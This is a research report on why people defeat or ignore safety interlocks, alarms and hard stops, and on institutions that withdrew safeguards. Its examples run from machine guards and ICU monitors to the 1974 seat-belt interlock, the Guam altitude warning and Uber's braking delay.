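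The researchers sorted the influences into those that predispose an operator to defeat an interlock, those that enable it, and those that reinforce the habit afterwards. Poor machine design was a prominent influence. Many operators thought the standard guards impractical because they could not see the work or because the guard did not suit an unusually shaped component. Procter, in *How to design machine guards to deter defeating of interlocks*, notes that the research was qualitative, and HSE warns that the findings may not hold for the whole industry. The research therefore helps explain why operators defeat interlocks, but it cannot be used to estimate a rate for each type of machine.

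### Rating the incentive before anyone acts on it

If the machine creates the incentive to bypass, a designer can look for that incentive before the machine is sold. IFA developed an assessment scheme for this purpose and now also offers it as a web application. ISO 14119, the international standard for interlocks on guards, adopts the idea. The result matters to manufacturers because DGUV's *Prevent the defeating of safeguards* treats any machine with a high incentive to defeat as unsafe and says companies must not operate it.

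The assessor lists every task that people perform on the machine, including rare ones such as cleaning. For each task, the assessor asks whether it is possible with the safeguard active, and then rates how much a person would gain in speed, visibility or ease by bypassing it. A plus sign stands for a slight gain and two plus signs for a large one. An invented assessment of a CNC lathe with an interlocked door might look like this:

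| Task | Possible with the interlock active? | Gain from bypassing | Redesign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loading a workpiece | Yes, the spindle is at rest | None | None |
| Automatic cutting | Yes, but the operator sees little | + | Better window or a camera |
| Removing chips | Yes, but each stop interrupts production | + | Conveyor that carries the chips out |
| Touching off (bringing the tool into contact with the turning workpiece) | No | ++ | Slow set-up mode with an enabling switch |
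| Polishing with emery cloth | No | ++ | A holder that applies the cloth while the door is shut |

The last two tasks are deadlocks. For touching off, the designer adds a special operating mode to provide a way out of the deadlock. The operator selects this mode with a key, and the spindle then turns only slowly and only while the operator holds down an *enabling switch*. In the notation for social laws, the condition that forbids turning the spindle changes from "the door is open" to "the door is open, and the speed is above the limit or the switch is released". The operator then has a permitted action that advances the task, with other protection in place of the door. For polishing, the designer changes the task so that nobody needs to open the door.

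Choosing the speed limit is the difficult part. If the surface of a shaft 30 mm in diameter has to move past the tool at 60 metres a minute, the spindle has to make about 640 turns a minute, because each turn moves the surface about 0.094 metres (π × 0.03). If the set-up mode allows only 50 turns a minute, the surface moves at less than 5 metres a minute, which is too slow for the job. The German study found lathes whose set-up mode was too slow for polishing and touching off, so operators did those jobs in automatic mode with the safeguard defeated. *Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool to Prevent Bypassing Safeguards* suggests, as an example, a limit of a quarter of full speed, which would be 1,000 turns a minute on a lathe with a top speed of 4,000. That is fast enough for the shaft, but it could also injure someone badly.

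Designers can also make safeguards harder to defeat, for example with coded switches, or make defeat easier to detect, for example with plausibility checks by the machine's control system. Apfeld lists both in KANBrief, but he puts reducing the incentive to defeat safeguards first, and he regards anything a manufacturer adds after the design stage as merely corrective. He points out that machines with no safe mode for setting up or troubleshooting break European machinery law and cannot run unless someone defeats a safeguard. He finds it astonishing that operators also defeat safeguards on machines that do have safe modes, and blames poor visibility and slow working.

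Some evidence on how well such ratings work comes from the study that suggested the quarter-speed limit, which tested a longer version of the scheme with safety practitioners in four companies. Its tool lists 72 possible incentives and rates the probability of bypassing as low, moderate, significant or high. Some incentives are close to a deadlock, such as having to remove a safeguard because the machine has no operating mode for the task, while others are about convenience.

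The published results cover 46 combinations of a task and a safeguard. The practitioners rated 20 of them significant or high. They recorded that there was no suitable operating mode in 17 of those 20, but in only 7 of the 26 with lower ratings. The deadlock explanation predicts this pattern, but the ratings track convenience just as closely. The practitioners recorded that bypassing made the work easier in 18 of the 20 higher-rated combinations and in 7 of the other 26. The two causes occurred together too often for the results to separate them.

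The same people identified the incentives and estimated the probability of bypassing, so the two were not independent. To judge the tool's accuracy, the researchers asked the practitioners whether its ratings fitted their workplace. A stronger test would compare the ratings with later inspections of the machines. It could also show whether operators stop defeating an interlock once they have a usable set-up mode. The ratings for one company's robot cell suggest that they might not always stop. The practitioners rated bypassing there as highly probable while someone was teaching the robot its movements. They did not record a missing operating mode, but they did record that the safeguard took extra time and slowed production.

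## What do frequent false alarms and hard stops do to the people who receive them?

Alarms interrupt people without blocking them, so if people ignore or disconnect alarms, interruptions alone can make a safeguard less effective. Much of the evidence comes from medicine, where hospital software ranges from warnings that a doctor can dismiss to blocks that only a pharmacist can lift.

### Alarm loads in intensive care

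In intensive care, a bedside monitor tracks each patient's heart rhythm, blood pressure, breathing and blood oxygen. It gives an alarm when a reading passes a set limit or its software detects an abnormal rhythm. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) recorded every such alarm in five intensive care units in San Francisco throughout March 2013. The 461 patients set off 2,558,760 alarms. Most appeared only as text on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound. There were 187 audible alarms per occupied bed per day, or about one every eight minutes.

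Four nurse scientists then checked 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms of six important kinds against the stored recordings and judged 88.8% of them false. Many false alarms had simple causes. Toothbrushing, for example, can produce a signal that resembles a lethal rhythm. One patient, whose heart signal was weak in six of the monitor's seven leads, accounted for 5,725 of the alarms. Even if all of those were false, about 80% of the other patients' alarms would still be false.

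A true alarm may also need no response. There were 3,861 alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast heart rhythm that can be fatal, and 502 of them were true. One patient, whose implanted device ended each episode, accounted for 334 of the true alarms. Of the other 168, 12 lasted at least 30 seconds, the point at which guidelines call for treatment. All 12 were life-threatening, and five of the six patients who had them died. On average, a nurse would have had to check more than 300 ventricular tachycardia alarms to find one that required treatment.

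Staff were allowed to adjust the monitors to reduce alarms but often didn't. One patient with a persistent irregular heartbeat averaged 211 alarms an hour over six days. The nurse could have turned one kind of alarm into a silent message and raised the heart-rate limit from 130 to 150, but did neither. Only a third of patients with pacemakers had the monitor's pacemaker setting switched on.

Drew and colleagues counted alarms but did not count how often people responded to them. They cite a death that the press publicised in 2010 as an example of the danger of ignoring alarms. The patient's monitor had given several low-heart-rate alarms before a cardiac arrest, but nobody working on the unit that day recalled hearing them.

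Recent papers describe a similar alarm load. *Associations of alarm fatigue with occupational burnout and sleep quality* estimates that 85% to 99% of alarms are false or clinically insignificant, with up to 1,000 alarms in a shift. An older review, *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses*, gives the same range, so it is a repeated estimate rather than a new count. The older review also estimates that intensive care nurses spend 35% of their working time responding to alarms. According to *Alarm fatigue mitigation through nurse empowerment*, alarm limits that don't fit the patient's condition are still the main cause of false alarms.

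The link between this alarm load and alarm fatigue is less firmly established than the load itself. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* notes that researchers generally accept the link but lack evidence of its size and have no agreed way to measure alarm fatigue. In *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses*, a survey of 70 nurses at a German university hospital, those who worked more than eight days a month did not report significantly more alarm fatigue than those who worked fewer. This is only weak evidence against the link, because the sample was small and the most fatigued nurses may have cut their hours. *Correlates of burnout among Chinese ICU nurses*, a meta-analysis, found a correlation of 0.55 between alarm fatigue and burnout. Alarms could contribute to burnout, but burnout could also make alarms harder to bear.

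### Matching responses to reliability

Laboratory experiments can vary an alarm's reliability while holding everything else constant. In a 1995 study by James Bliss, Richard Gilson and John Deaton, students worked on a demanding task while alarms of varying reliability interrupted them. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the share of alarms that were true, so if a quarter were true, they answered roughly a quarter of all alarms. The other 10% or so answered either all of the alarms or none.

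Matching sounds like a sensible compromise, but it is never the cheapest policy when true and false alarms look the same. Suppose a share q of alarms is true, a response costs w, and ignoring a true alarm costs H. Someone who answers a share r of the alarms at random pays, on average,

rw + (1 − r)qH per alarm.

This expression is linear in r, so the expected loss is lowest when r is either 0 or 1. It is best to answer every alarm if qH is greater than w, and none if it is smaller. Suppose 10% of alarms are true, a response takes one minute, and a missed true alarm is as bad as losing 100 minutes. Answering every alarm then loses one minute per alarm, and answering none loses an average of ten. Matching, which here means answering 10% of alarms, loses an average of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 100 = 9.1 minutes per alarm, which is nearly as bad as ignoring every alarm.

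If nurses in San Francisco had matched in this way, they would have missed almost 90% of the true heart-rhythm alarms. They probably did not, because a nurse can often tell a false alarm from a true one by looking at the patient or the screen. The experiment is most relevant where such a check is impossible or takes too long.

### Smoke alarms that residents disconnect

Matching is a way of ignoring alarms. The closest thing to an experiment on whether false alarms also lead people to disable a safeguard comes from household smoke alarms. An *ionisation* alarm passes a small electric current between two electrodes and sounds when particles disturb it. A *photoelectric* alarm sounds when smoke scatters a beam of light into a sensor. Both types warn of fire, but cooking sets off ionisation alarms more often, so comparing the two shows how people treat similar safeguards with different false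 alarm rates.

*Ionization and photoelectric smoke alarms in rural Alaskan homes* (Fazzini, Perkins and Grossman, 2000) compared four Inupiat villages above the Arctic Circle. Homes in two villages received photoelectric alarms, and homes in the other two received ionisation alarms. After six months, the homes with ionisation alarms had more than eight times the rate of false alarms of the homes with photoelectric ones. Residents had disconnected 11 of the ionisation alarms (19%) but only two of the photoelectric alarms (4%). The study compared whole villages and did not assign homes at random, and the result depends on 13 disconnected alarms.

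A larger study in King County, Washington, did use random assignment. *Randomized controlled trial of ionization and photoelectric smoke alarm functionality* (Mueller, Sidman and colleagues, 2008) followed 761 households on low to middle incomes. Nine months after installation, 20% of the ionisation alarms no longer worked, compared with 5% of the photoelectric alarms. The most common reason for both types was a disconnected or missing battery. According to the University of Washington's *Not all smoke alarms created equal* (2008), residents most often cited nuisance alarms as their reason for removing or disconnecting a smoke alarm.

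*Smoke Alarms by Type and Battery Life in Rural Households* (Yang, Peek-Asa and colleagues, 2008) reports a trial in rural Iowa that seems to contradict these results. The trial randomly assigned alarm types to 643 households and found no significant difference between types in how many alarms still worked after a year.

| | Alaska | Washington | Iowa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assignment | By village | Random | Random |
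| Follow-up | 6 months | 9 months | 12 months |
| False alarms | Over 8 times as frequent with ionisation | More with ionisation | At least one from 12.3% of ionisation and 5.4% of photoelectric alarms |
| Ionisation alarms out of use | 19% disconnected | 20% not working | 8.6% not working |
| Photoelectric alarms out of use | 4% disconnected | 5% not working | 6.5% not working |

The Iowa trial contradicts the other evidence less than it appears to. Yang and colleagues also report why alarms had stopped working. By their percentages, about 46 of the 973 ionisation alarms (4.7%) had a missing or disconnected battery, compared with about 17 of the 1,018 photoelectric ones (1.7%). That ratio is close to the one in Washington, where Mueller and colleagues found ionisation alarms 2.7 times as likely to be out of use or gone after 15 months. Other failures were slightly more common among the photoelectric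 alarms and obscured the difference. People may also have removed some of the batteries because they were dead or needed for something else. Few alarms of either type in Iowa had batteries missing or disconnected, perhaps because seven out of eight ionisation alarms there gave no false alarm all year.

Yang and colleagues report results from a trial in inner London that are harder to reconcile with the other studies. Only half of the alarms still worked after 15 months, and ionisation alarms with long-life lithium batteries were the most likely to last. Still, the two studies with the biggest differences support the idea that frequent false alarms lead people to dismantle even a safeguard that doesn't block anything. The CPSC, the US regulator of consumer products, also lists nuisance alarms as the leading reported reason residents disable smoke alarms.

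In the decision model described earlier, removing a smoke alarm's battery takes almost no effort and ends the interruptions for good. Manufacturers have tried to discourage this. By 2012, most US smoke alarms with lithium batteries had a sealed battery compartment, which makes them harder to disable, and a "hush" button, which lets people stop the noise without dismantling the alarm.

### Drug warnings that clinicians override

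When a doctor orders a drug on a hospital computer, the software may warn of a high dose, an allergy, or an interaction with another drug. Most of these warnings are "soft stops", which the doctor can dismiss, sometimes after giving a reason. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a systematic review, reports that clinicians override 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts. *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing* (Bell, Garfield and colleagues, 2018) reports that prescribers observed on three cardiology wards in an English hospital overrode 69% of 199 alerts.

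A high override rate isn't necessarily bad. If 90% of warnings are irrelevant and clinicians override exactly those, 90% is the ideal rate. But *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how overriding can become a habit that makes clinicians overlook the true warnings too. Approval prompts for AI agents might well have the same effect.

Some warnings are useless because they appear at the wrong time or give the user no way to act. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* gives several examples from hospital records software. One alert told doctors that nobody had verified a new patient's home medications, but it appeared if they opened the relevant form before the pharmacist had finished with it. Another was supposed to make nurses request a specialist suicide assessment but gave them no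 way to request one. The only quick response to such an alert is to dismiss it.

### A near hard stop for two drugs

A hospital could stop clinicians from dismissing warnings. Brian Strom, an epidemiologist at the University of Pennsylvania, and his colleagues tested this approach in a randomised trial published in 2010. The trial concerned warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic. Patients who take both are much more likely to have bleeding complications.

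The researchers randomly assigned 1,981 doctors and nurse practitioners at two Philadelphia hospitals to two groups. In the control group, a pharmacist telephoned anyone who ordered both drugs, which was the hospitals' usual practice. In the other group, the software blocked the order. Penn Medicine, the university's health system, calls this a "nearly hard stop" because clinicians could still get past it by a deliberately inconvenient method. According to HealthExec's *AIM Feature*, they could either enter on the order that the antibiotic was to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia or call the pharmacist.

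The block had a large effect on prescribing. A response counted as desirable if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes of the alert. This happened after 111 of 194 alerts in the hard-stop group (57.2%), but only 20 of 148 in the control group (13.5%).

However, the university's ethics board stopped the trial after about six months because four patients in the hard-stop group had not received a drug when they needed it. Two went without warfarin and two without the antibiotic, some for as long as three days, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*. Penn Medicine reports that none of them was harmed. The board had at first rejected the study because it thought the hard stop was so obviously effective that withholding it from the control group would be unethical.

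There were four delays among 194 alerts, or about one per 49. Judging whether that was too many requires knowing how many bleeds the block prevented, but the trial's main outcome was only whether clinicians reordered the drug. Fewer simultaneous prescriptions probably meant fewer bleeds, but the trial was far too small to show it.

The trial complicates the argument about deadlock in two ways. First, some patients waited days for treatment even though the block had exits and clinicians reordered the drug within ten minutes after 43% of the alerts. An exit will not always prevent delays if someone has to remember it and make the effort to use it. Second, a false block can do harm when people comply with it. The institution withdrew this safeguard because of the delays, not because anyone had defeated it, and went back to relying on pharmacists' telephone calls. About 300 patients a year continued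 to receive both drugs, in some cases for good reason.

Other hard stops have worked better. TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care* summarises a Yale University review of 32 articles. Hard stops changed behaviour more than soft ones in three of the four studies that compared the two directly. Three of the ten studies that reported on users' experience found poor acceptance and workarounds. In one, doctors had to record the purpose of chemotherapy before they could finish a note, so they avoided the template that contained the question. In another, the researchers suspected that users entered false data to stay below the threshold for the block. In the third, many doctors clicked through a compulsory pain assessment by the fastest route, even when this produced contradictory records.

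Two studies in the review reported that users accepted hard stops well, but didn't credit this to extensive consultation with them. In one, the researchers thought users probably accepted the hard stop because it appeared infrequently. This supports the claim that frequency matters, but it is their interpretation of a single case. Several other studies attributed good acceptance to involving users and responding quickly to their complaints. ISMP's *A hard look at hard stops and workarounds* (2023), a bulletin on medication safety, similarly advises hospitals to let physicians and pharmacists help decide where to put hard stops.

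### Workarounds to barcode checks

Many hospitals require a nurse to scan the barcodes on the patient's wristband and the medicine before giving a dose. The software then checks that the patient, drug, dose, route and time are right. *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues, 2008) identified 15 types of workaround and 31 types of cause. The researchers observed and shadowed nurses at two hospitals, interviewed staff at five, examined a month of computer logs from four, and attended meetings.

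The causes included smudged or torn labels, drugs without a barcode, wristbands that patients had chewed or soaked, failing batteries, patchy wireless coverage and emergencies. In one example, the pharmacy sent two 20 mg tablets for a 40 mg dose, but the scanner would accept only the barcode of a single 40 mg tablet. The nurse had the correct dose but could not scan it successfully. This was a false block, and it would have been a task deadlock if the software had not allowed an override.

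Nurses could override an alert by recording a reason, so each override left a record of the failed check. They overrode alerts for 10.3% of the medications they charted (31,772 of 307,698).

Other workarounds were true bypasses. Nurses printed extra copies of a patient's wristband barcode and stuck them on door frames, supply rooms or the scanner itself, and some wore several patients' barcodes on their sleeves. Others scanned one packet several times instead of scanning each packet. Some computer carts were too big for the patient's room, so nurses left the cart in the corridor and took only the scanner inside, where they could not see an on-screen warning that the medicine was for someone else.

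A copied wristband is more dangerous than an override because it passes the check, so the log shows a correct scan even if the nurse is standing beside the wrong patient. The 10.3% therefore measures how often nurses overrode the check, not how often they bypassed it. Similarly, the list of 31 causes shows how many kinds of obstacle there were but not which of them led to the most workarounds. Bypassing was widespread in this system even though nurses could override the check, perhaps because recording a reason for every dose takes longer than scanning a copy from a door frame.

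These problems have persisted despite better equipment. *Barcoding Better Not So Fast* (2021), a Patient Safety Solutions newsletter, describes an observational study from the same year that found barcode problems still rampant. It also describes the first nurse its author saw use a new barcode system. The label on the medicine was smudged, so the nurse copied the details from the order on the computer, which made the check meaningless.

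### False alerts that people still heed

The "cry wolf" effect is the idea that people stop responding after too many false alarms. Christopher Wickens and colleagues looked for it among US air traffic controllers, whose software gives a conflict alert when two aircraft seem likely to come too close. In a study published in 2009, they analysed 495 alerts from actual operations, along with the aircraft's tracks and the controllers' actions. They classed 45% of the alerts as false, and the share ranged from 28% to 58% between control centres.

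Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered. But Wickens and colleagues found no evidence that these were true alerts, or that controllers at those centres responded more slowly. Controllers had often noticed a conflict and redirected an aircraft before the alert appeared. This suggests that the alerts they ignored didn't need a response.

The finding is limited because the researchers could not assign false-alert rates to centres at random, and because even the worst centre had a much lower rate than the intensive care units in San Francisco. It also does not apply to every warning in air traffic control. Before an airliner crashed at Guam in 1997, the authorities had inhibited a low-altitude warning there because of nuisance alerts.

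Tornado warnings in the United States have a higher false-alarm rate, about three quarters, and the evidence on the effect of these false alarms is divided. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and found more deaths and injuries where the local share of false alarms was higher. Expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher when that share was one standard deviation higher. Their data covered casualties but not behaviour, so they had to infer that people had paid less attention to the warnings.

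Surveys of residents have produced conflicting results. Joseph Trainor and colleagues reported in 2015 that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take protective action, even though their own estimates of the false-alarm rate were unrelated to the actual rate. In 2019, JungKyu Rhys Lim and colleagues published four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern states, in which the county's actual false-alarm rate did not predict whether people took shelter. Residents who believed that false alarms were common were more likely to say they would act. People may not do in a storm what they say in a survey, so the casualty figures deserve at least as much weight. False tornado warnings may well reduce the response somewhat, but most people clearly do not stop responding altogether.

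### Checking, understanding and interruption

Three features help explain why false alarms do much more damage in some settings than in others. The comparison below is a judgement based on very different studies, none of which varied all three features.

| Signal | Can the person check it cheaply? | Do false alarms make sense to them? | Does it interrupt other work? | Main response to false alarms |
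|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care monitor | Only by looking at the patient or recording | Sometimes | Yes, many times an hour | Slow or missing responses |
| Smoke alarm near a kitchen | Yes | Yes | Yes, until it stops | Disconnection |
| Drug warning | If they know the patient well | Often | Yes, during ordering | Overriding |
| Aircraft conflict alert | Yes, on the radar display | Usually | Little | Ignoring mainly false alerts |
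| Tornado warning | Partly, from the sky and forecasts | Usually, since the storm is real | Rarely | Disputed |

People are less likely to miss true alarms when they can easily check whether an alarm is true. A controller who can see both aircraft on the radar display doesn't need to guess, so response matching doesn't apply. But an intensive care nurse who is busy with one patient when another's monitor sounds has to leave the first patient to check. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* points out that such nurses often look after several patients at once and have to choose between simultaneous alarms.

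A false alarm that makes sense may also do less harm to trust. If a tornado warning covers a whole county and the tornado touches down ten miles away, residents may consider it a near miss. But when a monitor signals cardiac arrest in a patient who is sitting up and talking, the nurse learns only that the monitor is unreliable.

People disconnect kitchen smoke alarms even when they can see that the smoke comes from a frying pan and understand why the alarm went off, because the noise continues whether or not they believe the alarm. Interruption therefore seems to drive people to disable a device, while difficulty in checking its alarms seems to make them miss true ones.

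This also suggests why hard stops need more care than warnings. A warning lets people act on what they know, so a doctor who is sure that a patient needs both drugs can dismiss it in a second. With a hard stop, quickly seeing that the alarm is wrong doesn't help unless people can override it just as quickly. The nurse with two 20 mg tablets could see at a glance that the dose was right, but the scanner still rejected it.

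## When have institutions withdrawn a safeguard because it intervened too often?

A single decision by an organisation or legislature can remove a safeguard from everyone it protects, whereas an operator who defeats a guard usually removes it from one machine. The institution often leaves a record of its reasons, which can help show whether it withdrew the safeguard for intervening too often or because of cost, politics or poor management.

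### The seat-belt interlock on 1974 cars

Few Americans wore seat belts in the early 1970s. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) wanted car makers to fit air bags or automatic belts, but technical and political obstacles delayed both. According to *Buckling Up* (2004), a Transportation Research Board study requested by Congress, NHTSA turned to other devices in the meantime. From January 1972, new cars without automatic protection had to have a warning light and a buzzer that ran for at least a minute if someone in the front seat was unbelted. Drivers silenced the buzzer by knotting the belt or fastening it permanently behind the seat.

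NHTSA therefore required an interlock on such cars from 15 August 1973. The starter motor would not run until the people in the front seats had sat down and then pulled out or buckled their belts. Because the order mattered, people could no longer bypass the system by leaving a belt permanently fastened.

NHTSA had done little testing. The Transportation Research Board could find only one earlier study that the agency had funded, which compared seat belt use in rental cars. Drivers wore belts on 23% of trips in cars with no reminder, 49% to 51% in cars with reminders, and 56% in cars with an interlock. The difference between the interlock and the reminders was not significant. In each group with a device, a third of the drivers said they would disconnect it in their own car.

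Westefeld and Phillips (1975), in *Safety Belt Interlock System*, measured what happened on the road. Observers in 19 cities recorded belt use in cars that had stopped at junctions, and the researchers checked the licence plates against state records to confirm the model year. These are the figures for autumn 1974 (they did not check the plates of the oldest cars):

| Cars | If a front belt was unfastened | Lap and shoulder belt worn | Lap belt only | No belt |
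|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 models | The engine would not start | 41% | 10% | 49% |
| 1973 models | Light and buzzer | 5% | 23% | 72% |
| 1966–1971 models | Little or no warning | 5% | 11% | 84% |

Some of the rise in shoulder belt use probably came from a new one-piece design that joined the lap and shoulder belts. But 51% of people in the 1974 cars wore a belt of any kind, compared with 28% in the 1973 cars.

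The 41% was already down from 64% in February. The season doesn't explain the fall, because in a larger set of observations without the plate checks, use of both belts in 1974 cars fell from 58% in February 1974 to 34% in February 1975.

Telephone interviews with 2,226 drivers of 1974 cars help explain the decline. A third said someone had disabled the interlock, usually by unplugging the sensor that detected a person in the seat. Another 13% tricked it, for example by buckling the belt behind their backs. The share with a disabled interlock rose from 30% among people who had owned the car for up to six months to 40% among those who had owned it for 15 to 18 months.

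### Did the interlock block people wrongly?

Nobody counted the interlock's false blocks, but the interviews give some idea of how common they were. Nine per cent of drivers said their car had failed to start even after they fastened the belt. They would have been unable to drive until they found a way round the fault. The interlock also stopped people from starting the engine to warm it up, work on it or move the car in the driveway. Six per cent of all drivers, or about one in eight of those who bypassed the interlock, gave this as a main reason for doing so.

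Most of the interlock's blocks were probably correct, since they stopped someone who was about to drive without a belt. Nearly every driver could quickly proceed by buckling up, so the interlock seldom left anyone stuck, yet 46% of drivers bypassed it.

The decision model from earlier in the report can explain this. Suppose a driver starts the car four times a day and buckling the belt takes five seconds each time. That adds up to ten minutes a month, so a driver who spends five minutes unplugging the sensor makes up that time in two weeks.

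Westefeld and Phillips found that people who drove more defeated the interlock more often. The defeat rate was 28% among people who drove under 10,000 miles a year and 43% among those who drove at least 20,000. This is what we would expect if frequency matters, but it is only rough evidence, because high mileage can mean long trips rather than many starts. Richer drivers also defeated the interlock more often, possibly because they drove more.

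Discomfort seems to have mattered at least as much. The researchers counted how many of five comfort complaints each driver made. Among drivers with no complaints, 72% said they usually wore both belts, compared with 7% of those with three or more. The contrast is somewhat exaggerated because two of the five complaints were having bypassed the interlock and wearing the shoulder belt wrongly, both because of discomfort. Still, a more comfortable belt might have kept many drivers from bypassing the interlock, even if it intervened just as often.

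### Congress ends the requirement

People who comply with a safeguard can still want it abolished. Of drivers who usually wore both belts, 41% had an unfavourable impression of the interlock, compared with 59% of all drivers. TIME's *A No to Belts and Bags* reported that the "volume and vehemence of constituent mail" had impressed members of the House of Representatives. The House voted 339 to 49 for an amendment to end the interlock requirement.

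U.S. Congress' *Public Law 93-492* (1974), a wider vehicle safety act dated 27 October, finally barred federal standards from requiring an interlock or a continuous buzzer, or accepting either one as a way to comply. The act also prohibited manufacturers, dealers and repair shops from knowingly disabling required safety equipment, but it exempted the interlock and the buzzer, so a dealer could legally disconnect the interlock on an existing car. In his statement on the bill (Ford Library, 1974), President Gerald Ford called the interlock's goal "laudable" but the device "intensely unpopular".

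A dispute over air bags also played a part. The same section of the act restricted NHTSA's power to require them, and Congress could normally veto within 60 days any new standard that manufacturers could not meet with belts alone. TIME linked the House vote to this dispute and reported that few members seemed to realise how far the amendment would reach.

A warning light and chime that lasted four to eight seconds replaced the interlock. NHTSA tested this reminder on rental cars at Phoenix airport, according to the Transportation Research Board. Of the drivers with the reminder, 13.1% wore both belts, compared with 12.8% of those without one. The difference was not significant.

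Until Congress removed it, the interlock protected far more people than its replacement later did, even after a third of owners had disabled it. A strict mechanism can therefore still protect more people than a less strict one after many people have disabled it.

Belt use then stayed low for a decade. The trade magazine Automotive Fleet reported on a later NHTSA survey, which found that overall use had dropped from 25% to about 20% in three years and that many owners had disconnected their interlocks. By 1984 the observed rate was 14%. It rose to 62% by 1992, after 42 states and the District of Columbia had passed laws requiring people to wear belts. The Transportation Research Board considers these laws one of the most effective measures. They raised the expected penalty for going without a belt, but unbelted drivers could still start their cars.

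### Belt rules since the ban

The ban also kept NHTSA from requiring much milder safeguards. In 1998 a petitioner asked the agency to require better reminders, and it replied that it had no authority to require a sound outside the first eight seconds. Ford voluntarily introduced a longer reminder in some model-year 2000 vehicles. If the driver was still unbelted after about 65 seconds, a chime and a flashing light came on for six seconds, stopped for 30, and repeated this cycle for up to five minutes.

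Congress relaxed the law in 2012. The earlier text in the U.S. Code (2009) prohibited any standard that would "require or allow" compliance through an interlock, and it limited buzzers to eight seconds. The U.S. Code's *Nonuse of safety belts* (2013) prohibits only standards that require an interlock and has no limit on buzzers. NHTSA may now accept an interlock as a way to comply, but in 2013 it refused BMW's request to do so because it wanted more research on whether interlocks increase belt use.

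General Motors offered a less restrictive interlock on some 2015 cars for company fleets. According to The Day's *Seat belt interlocks can increase restraint use, IIHS finds*, it stopped an unbelted driver from shifting into gear for only 30 seconds. The engine started normally, so the driver could warm it up, and a faulty sensor caused a short delay instead of immobilizing the car. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) tested the system and concluded that interlocks can increase belt use.

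In January 2025 NHTSA issued a rule that requires stronger seat belt warnings for the front seats and adds warnings for the rear seats. The first audible warning in front must last at least 30 seconds unless the person buckles up or leaves the seat, or a second warning takes over. NHTSA estimated that the rule would save about 50 lives a year. The front-seat part was due to take effect in September 2026 and the rear-seat part a year later. In April 2026, NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection, Seat Belt Reminder Systems* (2026) moved both dates to September 2028. This time NHTSA acted because manufacturers needed longer to redesign instrument panels and test software, not because drivers had complained.

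### The altitude warning at Guam

On 6 August 1997, Korean Air flight 801 flew into high ground while approaching the airport on Guam. According to the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA's) *Boeing 747-300*, 228 of the 254 people on board died. The FAA ran the island's radar facility, whose software included a minimum safe altitude warning. The warning alerts a controller when an aircraft is dangerously low, so that the controller can warn the crew, but it cannot control the aircraft.

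Investigators from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigation agency, found that the warning could operate in almost none of Guam's airspace. *Guam ARTS-11A MSAW Chronology* (1997), a document from the investigation, traces this to software settings from March 1993 that confined the warning to a ring between 54 and 55 nautical miles out. That ring covers only 3.6% of the area within its outer edge, since (55² − 54²) / 55² = 0.036, and an aircraft about to land is much closer in than that.

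The change was deliberate and, according to the chronology, was meant to eliminate "numerous nuisance low altitude alerts". Without a count, it is unclear whether controllers faced a few such alerts a day or hundreds. The motive is still clearer than in the seat-belt case, because the document gives no other reason for the change.

The NTSB attributed the crash mainly to the captain's failure to brief and fly the approach properly, and to the first officer's and flight engineer's failure to monitor him. It found that the captain's fatigue and Korean Air's inadequate training contributed to those failures. It also found that the FAA contributed to the accident by deliberately inhibiting the warning and by failing to manage the system adequately.

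The NTSB found that if the warning had not been inhibited, a controller would have seen the alert, the tower would have passed it on, and the crew could have acted in time to avoid the accident. It also found the FAA's quality assurance for the system inadequate. The FAA (2022) has republished these findings, but its own summary of the case attributes the inhibition to "reliability concerns" and omits the criticism of its management.

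Frequent nuisance alerts can explain why someone wanted fewer alerts, but not why the settings removed nearly all of them or were still in place at the time of the crash. Rasmussen's account of layered defences fits the settings' persistence well. While crews flew their approaches correctly, the missing warning had no visible effect, so nothing prompted anyone to restore it.

### Emergency braking in Uber's test car

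On 18 March 2018 an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle was a modified Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). An operator sat at the wheel to take over if necessary.

The system detected Herzberg about six seconds before the impact but kept changing its classification of her. According to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, the system treated her as a new object after each change. It therefore lost track of her earlier path and could not calculate that a collision was likely.

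About a second before the collision, the system determined that it could not avoid her. Full braking would still have made the impact less severe, but Uber's engineers had added a feature called "action suppression" to prevent extreme manoeuvres in response to false alarms. The feature held back any planned braking for one second while the system handed control to the operator.

Insurance Journal's *Uber Disabled Brake of Self-Driving Car in Arizona Fatal Crash* (2018), which summarises the NTSB's preliminary report, reports that the system determined that braking was needed 1.3 seconds before impact. A one-second delay would have left 0.3 seconds, in which a car at 40 miles an hour travels about five metres. The operator took hold of the steering wheel less than a second before impact and braked only afterwards.

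Such a delay can be a reasonable filter if most false detections disappear within a second and the system detects most real obstacles several seconds ahead. It does the most harm when the system detects a real obstacle late, and this system's tracking problem made late detections more likely. Better tracking would have reduced late detections and probably some of the false alarms that led the engineers to add the delay.

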